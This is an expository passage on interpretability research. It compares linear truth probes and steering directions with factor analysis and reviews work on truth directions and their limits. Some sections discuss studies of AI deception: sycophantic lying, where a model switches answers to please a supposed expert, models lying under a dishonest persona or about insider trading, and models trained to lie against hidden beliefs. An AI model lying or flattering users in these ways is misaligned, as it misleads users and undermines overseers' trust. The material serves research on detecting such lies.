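A linear probe's score, w·h + b, is determinate because it is calculated from the activations. As with a principal component, anyone with the weights and the input gets the same number. The strength of an SAE latent is also determinate once the SAE has been trained.

How the score relates to the concept remains open, and Guttman's arithmetic also applies here. If a probe's score correlates 0.9 with truth and 0.9 with some other attribute of the statements, truth and that attribute may correlate with each other as little as 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. A score that correlates highly with the intended concept can therefore correlate equally well with a rather different one. With truth, at least, a researcher can label new statements and check which of the two the score tracks.

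### More coordinates do not always help

An activation has thousands of coordinates, so it might seem that Piaggio's limit applies and that the indeterminacy would vanish anyway. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* extends his result to several correlated factors and proves that every form of the problem disappears as the number of observed variables goes to infinity. The factors need not be Gaussian. But the theorem has conditions:

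- The number of factors stays finite while the number of variables grows.
- Every factor affects a fixed fraction of the variables.
- The non-zero loadings, measured against the unexplained variation, do not shrink towards zero.

The first condition is doubtful for activations if wider networks represent more concepts, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. The second is plausible because a concept's direction usually involves many coordinates.

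The third condition is the most doubtful. Adding a test with a loading of 0.7 always adds information, but widening a network doesn't always do so. A direction of length 1, spread evenly over d coordinates, has a loading of 1/√d on each. The squared loadings sum to 1 for any d, so if the other variation in each coordinate stays the same, extra coordinates don't make the concept easier to estimate.

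The third condition can also fail when the unexplained parts of the coordinates correlate with one another. Suppose every coordinate has a loading of 0.7 on the concept, and the unexplained parts correlate 0.2 because something else moves all the coordinates together. Then R² cannot exceed 0.83, and Guttman's bound cannot exceed 0.66, even with infinitely many coordinates. This is the worst case, because the other influence has the same direction as the concept. If it had a different direction, the right weights could cancel it out.

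The paper suggests checking, for any data set, whether the inverse of the covariance matrix is nearly diagonal. If it is far from diagonal, a factor model with small leftover correlations describes the data poorly. Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for the model to describe the data well. There is little reason to expect activations to pass, because what is left over is everything else the network represents. Measuring how well a score predicts new labels gives better evidence than the theorem.

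### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

Because the weights of a good score cancel out other influences, they stop resembling the direction of the thing scored. In factor analysis, the loadings, F, have always been distinct from the weights for estimating the factors, Σ⁻¹F. In Spearman's data, classics has a loading of 0.95 and mathematics 0.77, so the factor affects them to a similar degree. But the scoring weight of classics is about five times that of mathematics, because classics has so little unique variance.

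With correlated noise, the difference can be more dramatic. Take activations with two coordinates. The average for true statements exceeds the average for false ones by (1, 0), so only the first coordinate differs between the classes. Within each class both coordinates have Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and the noise correlates 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best linear classifier multiplies this by the inverse of the noise covariance C:

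C⁻¹(1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.8)

The probe's weight vector is about 39 degrees from the difference of means. The second coordinate is useless for detecting truth by itself, but it predicts most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and leaves the gap between the classes at 1, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

However, (1, −0.8) is wrong as a description of truth. It implies that true statements have lower values on the second coordinate, but the two classes have the same average there. Steering along it would lower the second coordinate for no reason. The difference of means describes what changes between the classes, provided that they differ on average only in truth.

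Multiplying the weights by C recovers the direction. In this example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by C gives (0.36, 0), which lies along the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take this point from a 2014 paper on interpreting brain recordings by Haufe and colleagues, who call the weights a "filter" and the direction an "activation pattern". Factor analysts do the same thing when they multiply Σ⁻¹F by Σ to get the loadings.

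The gap varies with the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression weights with the difference of means for two concepts. The cosine between the two directions for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of 37 degrees, almost the same as in the example. The paper attributes the Qwen result to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because if the noise were equal in all directions, the best classifier would point along the difference of means however much the classes overlapped.

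### Detecting and steering compared

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They used a family of directions

w ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and C the covariance within the classes. When λ is very large, w is the difference of means. As λ falls, w takes more account of the noise. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from the difference of means. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate.

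They computed each direction's AUROC on held-out texts and then steered the model with that direction. Stronger steering has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one, and for sentiment as the change in its preference for positive words over negative ones.

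Detection worked best near λ = τ. The difference of means was clearly worse, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. The last two columns of the table give the steering effect at λ = τ as a multiple of the effect of the difference of means. The texts used to find the direction differed from the steering prompts in the first of these columns and matched them in the second.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Steering, different texts | Steering, matched texts |
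|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In Llama, a direction that detects truthfulness almost perfectly steers the model about a fifth to a third as strongly as one that detects it much less well. In 59 of 60 cases, covering ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

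The angles between the directions explain much of this. Those near the probe end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. The assumption that only the part of a push along the difference of means has any effect predicted the shape of the steering curves well in all six combinations of model and concept.

The difference of means is also an imperfect description, since in Gemma it contains a large component that neither detects nor steers. Gemma's figure was 1.30 mainly because removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompt cut the effect of the difference of means by two thirds. With different texts, a direction partway along the family steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference of means, but with matched texts this advantage remained only in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probes from a formula instead of training them, and their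 truthfulness data came from a single set of questions, so the exact figures may not hold for other probes.

The distinction also affects how a researcher moves a direction from one model to another. If the second model's activations are h′ = Mh, a steering direction v becomes Mv, but probe weights w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. When M is a rotation, the two rules are the same, which is why McCann could align his copies of Pythia without choosing between them. For models of different families, Sadeghi and Becker fitted more general maps on neutral text. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance AUROC after the move, while the difference of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect. The maps fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss.

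### Rotating towards the answer

Using labels to find a probe resembles rotating loadings towards a target, which is the pattern the analyst expected. Procrustes rotation was originally used for this. It is named after the robber in Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit the bed.

John Horn showed in 1967 that Procrustes rotation could make random data fit a hypothesis. Suppose the loadings of p tests on m factors are random, and each rotated factor can be any linear combination of the original ones. The squared cosine between the best combination and an arbitrary target column then averages m/p. With 20 tests, the cosine is about 0.5 for five factors and about 0.7 for ten, even though the target is unrelated to the data.

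In probing, the target is a list of labels, one per input, and the researcher fits a weighted sum of the d activation coordinates to it. If the labels for n inputs are random, the squared correlation between the best weighted sum and the labels is roughly d/n. With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 statements, random labels would therefore give a correlation of about 0.64.

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of 2,000 statements perfectly, provided that no statement's activation is a weighted sum of the others. The fit requires solving 2,000 equations, w·h = 1 for each statement labelled true and w·h = −1 for each one labelled false. The solutions form a family with 2,096 dimensions, so the training data do not determine the weights. Even with 8,194 points in general position, a linear probe with a constant term can separate the two classes for exactly half of all possible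 labellings.

The difference of means is less flexible, but it can also overfit. For example, suppose 2,000 random points in 4,096 dimensions, with equal noise in every coordinate, are split at random into "true" and "false" halves. Projecting these training points onto the difference between the two averages separates the halves with an AUROC of about 0.98. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer dimensions. Perfect separation on the training data is therefore no evidence that a model represents a concept.

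### Held-out data and control tasks

The simplest remedy is to test on examples that were not used to find the direction. A probe fitted to random labels does no better than guessing on new examples. Researchers should also not use the test data to make other choices, such as the layer or the value of λ. When Sadeghi and Becker looked for a direction that steered better than the difference of means, they chose the direction on one held-out set and measured its advantage on another.

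A random split can still leak information. Suppose a data set has ten statements about each of 200 cities, and each city has statements in both halves. A probe could learn a fact about the data set, such as that statements about Lagos are mostly labelled true, and use it on the test half. Keeping all the statements about a city in the same half prevents this.

*Control tasks*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed for probes in 2019, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The researcher gives each word, or here each city, a random label, keeps that label the same in every example, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so any success on held-out examples comes from recognising the cities. If a probe scores 95 per cent on truth and 90 per cent on the control task, its success on truth is weak evidence about the model, but if the control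 score is only 55 per cent, memorising cannot explain the result. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*.

The same idea works for steering. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) subtracts a model's mean activation for "incorrect" verdicts from its mean for "correct" verdicts, then adds the difference to the activations three quarters of the way through the network. Moving the activations one standard deviation in this direction raised the log-odds of a "correct" verdict by 2.39. Directions computed the same way from shuffled labels raised them by about 0.002, and random directions by 0.0001.

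So the effect depends on the labels, and not just any push would produce it. It also depends on the answer format. When the model gave its verdict as the letter A or B, the same push changed the log-odds by 1.30, but by only 0.46 with the letters in the other order. Part of the direction probably concerns the words "yes" and "no". Shuffling the labels could not have revealed this, because it breaks the link with both the words and the verdict.

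## One truth direction or many

Two kinds of model include both Spearman's general ability and Thurstone's separate ones, so psychologists no longer have to choose between them. In a *higher-order* model, general ability influences broad abilities, such as verbal and mathematical ability, and these influence test scores. In a *bifactor* model, every test loads directly on the general factor and also on one narrower factor, which is uncorrelated with the general one. Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, describe the higher-order model as the more common view of mental abilities.

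Sometimes no data could tell a higher-order model from a bifactor model. In the earlier example with two verbal and two mathematical tests, each test had a loading of 0.76 on its own ability, and the two abilities correlated 0.69. A higher-order model explains that correlation by a general ability on which verbal and mathematical ability each have a loading of √0.69 = 0.83. The general ability then has an indirect effect of 0.632 on each test, and the part of verbal or mathematical ability that it does not explain has a loading of 0.424. A bifactor model with direct loadings of 0.632 and 0.424 predicts the same correlations, which are 0.632² + 0.424² = 0.58 between tests of the same kind and 0.632² = 0.40 between tests of different kinds.

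With more tests of each ability, the higher-order and bifactor models can differ. In the higher-order model, the ratio of the general effect to the narrower one (here 1.49) must be the same for every test of a given ability. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment* therefore describes the higher-order model as a bifactor model with an added restriction.

Cucina and Byle collected 166 comparisons from 58 data sets with 1.7 million test takers, and the bifactor model fitted better in more than 90 per cent of them. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the bifactor model has fewer restrictions and removing a restriction can never worsen the raw fit. For the KABC-II, an intelligence test for children, *Factorial Validity of the German KABC-II at Ages 7 to 12* reports identical fit for the standard versions of the two models. *Factor Structure of the KABC-II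 at Ages 5 and 6* found the best versions of the two models equally good, although the bifactor models more often gave anomalous results such as negative variances.

The compromise therefore left open whether general ability affects each test directly or only through the broad abilities, and what the general factor is, since one can appear even without a general cause. *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models*, which concerns a general factor behind mental disorders, argues that such a factor is meaningful only if its domains are interchangeable. Otherwise, its meaning may depend on which domains the researcher happened to include. Researchers looking for truth directions have run into the same difficulty.

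### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would work even where people cannot supply the right answers. They relied on logic in place of labels. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features of a model's activations to behave this way. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has three steps:

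1. Write each yes–no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activation for each version.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the two words alone no longer separate the versions.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and minimise the average over all questions of

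(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving every version a probability of 0.5. As with a factor, the researcher still has to determine which end of the direction means "true".

On ten data sets, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. With these prompts, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. CCS therefore seemed to detect something other than the answer the model was about to give.

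A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logical condition does not single out knowledge. A probe gets zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has any chosen yes–no property, such as an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, just as they would for a perfect truth detector. The proof does not show that a *linear* probe could compute every such property, but the loss does not favor truth among the properties it can compute.

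Their experiments suggested that CCS finds whichever property is most prominent. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt containing a film review, which CCS can normally classify as positive or negative. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy at judging the reviews dropped to 50 per cent. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

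A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

PCA on the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations made much the same predictions as CCS, so those predictions probably depended mostly on the contrasting pairs and very little on the logical condition. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is their wording, and relies on the unstated assumption that knowledge is the next most prominent.

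### Linear structure and the word "not"

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used very simple sentences labeled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". In plots of the first two principal components of activations from Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, true and false statements formed clearly separate groups. Truth was therefore among the largest sources of variation in these data. This is partly a result of the design, because the sentences in each set differed in little else.

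One possible explanation was that the probes detected how probable the text was. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did worse than guessing on some sets of statements where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" would make the sentence false.

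They also used directions from statements about cities to change how the models judged Spanish–English translations. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for making the model as confident that a false statement was true as it was about true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 for shifting judgements from false to true and 0.90 for the reverse, while logistic regression weights scored only 0.13 and 0.19. This transfer from cities to translations is good evidence that the two topics share something.

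However, the direction may not represent truth. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation statements, so steering experiments on those statements cannot easily separate the two.

Earlier in 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found a geometric counterpart in Llama-2-13B. In the model's early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities was opposite to the direction for affirmative ones. The two directions were roughly at right angles in somewhat later layers and aligned in layers after that.

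Their explanation involved two features, truth and whether the city and the country are closely associated. The association is close in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. The direction from false to true statements is opposite for affirmative and negated statements if association is the more prominent feature, and the same for both if truth is.

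### Two directions, two descriptions

In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a model with two directions. One, here called g, is general and separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". The other, f, flips with negation. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from what the statements have in common, the activation is roughly

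h ≈ t·g + ts·f

| Statement | Truth, t | Polarity, s | Product, ts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, so for these statements f is Marks and Tegmark's association feature.

For affirmative statements s is +1, so the activation is t(g + f). For negated ones it is t(g − f). The sum and difference of the two directions,

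a = g + f and n = g − f

are therefore the truth directions for affirmative and for negated statements. Going the other way, g = (a + n)/2 and f = (a − n)/2. Someone who believes in one general truth and a separate association feature, and someone who believes in one kind of truth for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, are describing the same plane. When g and f are at right angles and equally long, switching between the descriptions is the same 45-degree turn that changed general ability into verbal and mathematical ability.

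The model also explains why probes failed. The inner product of a and n is

a·n = ‖g‖² − ‖f‖²

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along a, so this number determines how it scores negated ones. If f is longer than g, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. If the two are equally long, it does no better than guessing, and if g is longer, it correctly scores true negated statements above false ones.

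Training on both kinds of statement helps, but the result depends on the mixture. If a fraction q of the statements are affirmative, and half of each kind are true, the difference of means points along

g + (2q − 1)f

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, this is exactly g. With nine affirmative statements for every negated one, it is g + 0.8f, which is nearly equal to a. So this method finds a general direction only when the researcher balances the data.

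The rotation rules from factor analysis lead to different descriptions. Each statement lies along only one of a and n, so varimax applied to the scores, or any other rule that favours sparse scores, would give a and n. But in a balanced data set, truth and association are independent variables with two values each, so independent component analysis would give g and f. That independence is a property of the researcher's list of sentences and may not hold for ordinary text, where people seldom write sentences like "Paris is not in Japan."

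Better evidence comes from testing the directions on statements unlike those used to find them. *Truth is universal*, by Bürger and colleagues, reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements. According to its summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the classifier also detected a model's lies in 52 realistic scenarios with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression and 73 per cent for CCS.

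A reader of the summary asked whether g was a basic feature or a mixture of others, and was told that the experiments could not rule out a mixture. The reader worried that the features in such a mixture might occur together in English but not in French. The success on realistic scenarios makes this less likely, but no finite list of tests can exclude it.

### Layers, tasks and instructions

The inverted scores on negated statements described at the start come from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, which also repeated the analysis of g and f at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 0.10. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the flipping direction, whose share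 then declined.

If g and f are at right angles and these shares reflect their squared lengths, the angle between a and n is about 126 degrees at layer 7 and 90 degrees at layer 12. It shrinks towards zero in later layers, as it appeared to in Marks and Tegmark's plots of an older model. The even split between two directions therefore occurs only at a transitional layer. This favours the description with a general truth direction and a fading association, because separate directions for affirmative and negated statements would be nearly identical in the later layers.

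The paper also varied the difficulty of the task. A probe trained on affirmative statements about single cities worked well in later layers on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and". It did badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities.

Training on a closer task did not fix this. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Counting seems to be the obstacle, because the model can judge a list of two by checking both cities, and performance dropped as soon as a list had three. But longer lists also make longer sentences, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

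In arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers, presumably because the model first has to work out the answer. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", also worked on some factual statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple statements about cities. With two or three operations, the true and false equations were hard to separate along any direction. Failure on these longer equations is weak evidence about whether truth has a single direction, because the model may not have computed the answer at all.

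Instructions mattered too. Placing "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it raised the AUROC of the one-operation arithmetic probe on statements about cities to 1.00. Probes trained on simple facts with this instruction were almost at right angles to those trained without it, and in some layers the probes trained without it did much worse on activations from prompts that included it. Dropping the word "Answer:" mostly reversed the change of direction, so the question alone did not cause it. A researcher could therefore find two different "truth directions" for the same facts, in the same layer of the same model, by changing one word of the prompt.

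### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The broadest test so far is Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
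- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, and the false versions used several kinds of change so that the word "not" alone would not identify them. Each linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of the type it was trained on. Probes trained on any one type also worked well on the other four. This is strong evidence of something shared across the types, because true statements about Frodo's journey and the sides of a triangle have little in common except that they are true.

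Probes trained on the five types did barely better than guessing on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For *sycophantic lying*, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched. For *expectation-inverted lying*, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as the lie.

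Both results could reflect a change in what the model represents as true, because an expert's opinion is evidence. If so, a probe that tracks what the model currently represents as true should not respond when the model switches its answer. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or confidently, but this does not rule out such a change.

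The labels for expectation-inverted lying are the opposite of literal truth. A perfect detector of true statements should have an AUROC near 0 on them, and a detector of disobedience to the prompt should have one near 1, so an AUROC of 0.55 fits neither kind of detector.

A single probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one, including both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one domain had failed to find it. But a joint probe can succeed without any shared variable. Suppose true and false statements separate along a direction u in one domain and along a perpendicular direction v in another, and neither domain varies along the other's direction. The probe u + v classifies both domains perfectly, although it only adds two unrelated scores.

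A researcher can tell these cases apart by training a probe on all domains but one and testing it on the one left out. Probes trained on only one of the five truth types have already passed a harder version of this test by transferring to other types. Probes trained on other data failed the test on the two kinds of lie.

It is also unclear what the joint probe detects. It has to score true statements as honest in the five ordinary sets and as lies under the dishonest-person prompt, so it must combine truth with something about the context. Calling the result a truth direction is therefore imprecise.

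### Why similar probes can point in different directions

Other researchers had concluded from the angles between probes that truth has no common direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that truth classifiers trained on different tasks had little similarity and transferred poorly. Ying and colleagues show that the angle is a poor guide. In their data, the cosine between the probes for definitional and empirical truth was close to zero, but the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

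The explanation is that activations vary much more along some directions than others. The data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and a probe's weights along the rest hardly affect its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

The *Mahalanobis cosine* compares two probes using a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations. For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83.

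Across pairs of data sets, the weighted similarity predicted how well a probe trained on one would work on the other with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The high R² is less remarkable than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates its own data almost perfectly, another probe whose scores follow it closely must also do well there. The measure also requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so researchers cannot use it to predict whether an existing probe will fail on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

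Angles alone are weak evidence that two probes rely on different representations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found near right angles between probes with and without instructions, but the accompanying drops in AUROC are stronger evidence that the representations differ. Similarly, a factor analyst would want to know whether two sets of factor scores agree before declaring that two factors differ.

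### General, specific and in between

Ying and colleagues next looked for general and specific directions in the same activations. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from every activation, trained another probe, and repeated this. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, were accurate across all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on a test in which the model may lie about insider trading.

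A single general variable can produce several general directions. The earlier two-coordinate example had only one truth variable, and its best probe was (1, −0.8). If a researcher removes that direction, the remaining one is (0.8, 1), which still separates true from false with an AUROC of 0.63. Removing a probe's direction leaves part of the signal whenever that direction differs from the signal's. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not fully erase a concept.

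After removing the general directions, they trained new probes on each domain separately. Most of these probes still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others. This looks like a bifactor model, with general directions that apply to every domain and narrower ones that apply to only one.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that erases every linear trace of a chosen concept. Erasing one type of truth left probes for that type no better than guessing, while newly trained probes for the other types remained almost perfect on their own data. But each of these new probes now transferred to only some of the other domains. So the types rely on partly different directions, and the bifactor picture is too simple because some directions serve several domains but not all.

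Ying and colleagues summarised the pattern by fitting a model that divides the activations into subspaces, each shared by a particular group of domains. In the fitted model, subspaces shared by three to six domains had the most capacity. The fitting procedure penalised total capacity, which tends to favour shared subspaces because one of them can account for many successful transfers. Even with this penalty, the fit found no dominant subspace common to all domains, which counts against a single truth variable.

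The relation between domains can also change with training. Probes for the ordinary truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.62 in the chat-trained version. The AUROC also fell in Llama 3.1 8B, but in the Qwen models it fell only with more strongly regularised probes.

### Steering with general and specific directions

If a general direction is a variable the model uses, changing it should affect the model's answers. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same sort, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent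 to multiplying the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93.

The comparison also favoured the specific directions because most of them, like the test, came from factual data. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general direction, which may have failed because it contained some of the sycophancy direction. All these directions were also probe weights, which often steer much less well than the difference of means. The experiment therefore does not rule out a general truth variable in the model.

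Marks and Tegmark's result suggests the opposite, since their city direction strongly changed judgements about translations. But they asked the model to label a statement as true or false, whereas Ying and colleagues looked at the answer it would give to a question. A model could use one variable to judge statements but make little use of it when recalling facts.

### Weighing the three readings

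A single general truth variable is still the simplest explanation for the results on plain statements. It accounts for the transfer between facts, fiction and definitions, and for the way negated and affirmative statements come together in later layers. Learning such a variable may also help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a small artificial model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones. Separating true from false helped the model predict what came next, and it developed a linear truth direction. But Marks and Tegmark note that researchers cannot use simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

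The erasure experiments and the failures on counting and sycophantic lying fit several related truth variables better than a single one. There could still be a general variable as well, just as Spearman's general factor could exist alongside separate verbal and mathematical abilities. Ying and colleagues argue that directions of every degree of generality coexist.

Their joint probe, however, is best read as a summary of the data sets they pooled. Nobody drew the five truth types and the various kinds of lie from a defined population, and they are hardly interchangeable. Adding more sycophantic examples would probably move the joint direction towards them, just as the mixture of affirmative and negated statements changed where the difference of means fell between g and a.

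A truth direction that only summarizes several narrower ones may still be useful if it works on new data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 data sets and found that using more varied data sets improved performance on other tasks, while the number of examples mattered less. They take this as support for a universal direction, but a probe that summed many narrower directions would also work on more new tasks as its training data became more varied.

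Lie detection has not yet reached that level of generality. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. When a prompt led models to lie, the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models. All three did much worse on 13 models that Cooney trained to lie.

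## When a statistical factor stands for something real

Anyone who wants to explain or change a model's behaviour needs to know whether a truth direction corresponds to something the model computes with. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about general intelligence for a century, mostly without being able to intervene on it.

### Gould's objection and the realist reply

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of *reification*, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. Test scores correlate, and factor analysis condenses the correlations into one number per person. He argued that researchers then talk about that number as an entity in the head that makes people do well. SuperSummary's *The Mismeasure Of Man*, a study guide, quotes his remark that the first principal component is a "mathematical abstraction" and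 "not a 'thing' with physical reality".

Gould was right about principal components, which are weighted sums of test scores by construction. An analyst who proposes a common factor is making a bolder claim. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) connects this claim to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated things should have some shared causal structure behind them. The analyst looks for a variable that would make the correlations disappear if it were held constant, and proposes it as their cause. Scientists often learn about unseen things this way. Johnson gives the example of analyzing how 3,000 cells in butterflies' eyes respond to 100 wavelengths of light. Nobody would call it reification to say that the factors could help show how many kinds of cell there are.

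In 2003, Denny Borsboom and colleagues made the realist case for psychology, arguing that the standard factor model makes sense only if the factor exists and causes the scores. Otherwise an analyst would have no reason to treat the scores as depending on the factor rather than the factor as depending on the scores, the way a total depends on the numbers added up. They also pointed out that a factor can explain differences between people without corresponding to any process inside one person.

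So realism is a reasonable assumption to make when using the model, but a good fit does not confirm it.

### Thomson's counterexample

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general ability. Thomson supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, which he called "bonds". He left their nature open, so a bond could be an inherited trait, a piece of knowledge or a habit. In his model, each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the ones it uses.

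Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each with a variance of 1 across people, and every test uses 400 of them. Two tests then share about 160 elements, and only these contribute to their covariance. The covariance is therefore about 160 and the variance of each test is 400, so the correlation is about 160/400 = 0.4. Chance differences in overlap typically move this figure by only about 0.02 from pair to pair. A single factor with a loading of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 for every test fits these correlations, even though the model contains no general cause.

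The tests need not use equal numbers of elements. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, derives the expected correlation between two tests that use fractions p₁ and p₂ of N elements:

p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

In Thomson's model, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of two loadings, as in Spearman's theory. Johnson illustrates the search for a common cause with four tests whose loadings are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Four tests that used 64, 36, 25 and 16 per cent of Thomson's elements would have the same expected correlations.

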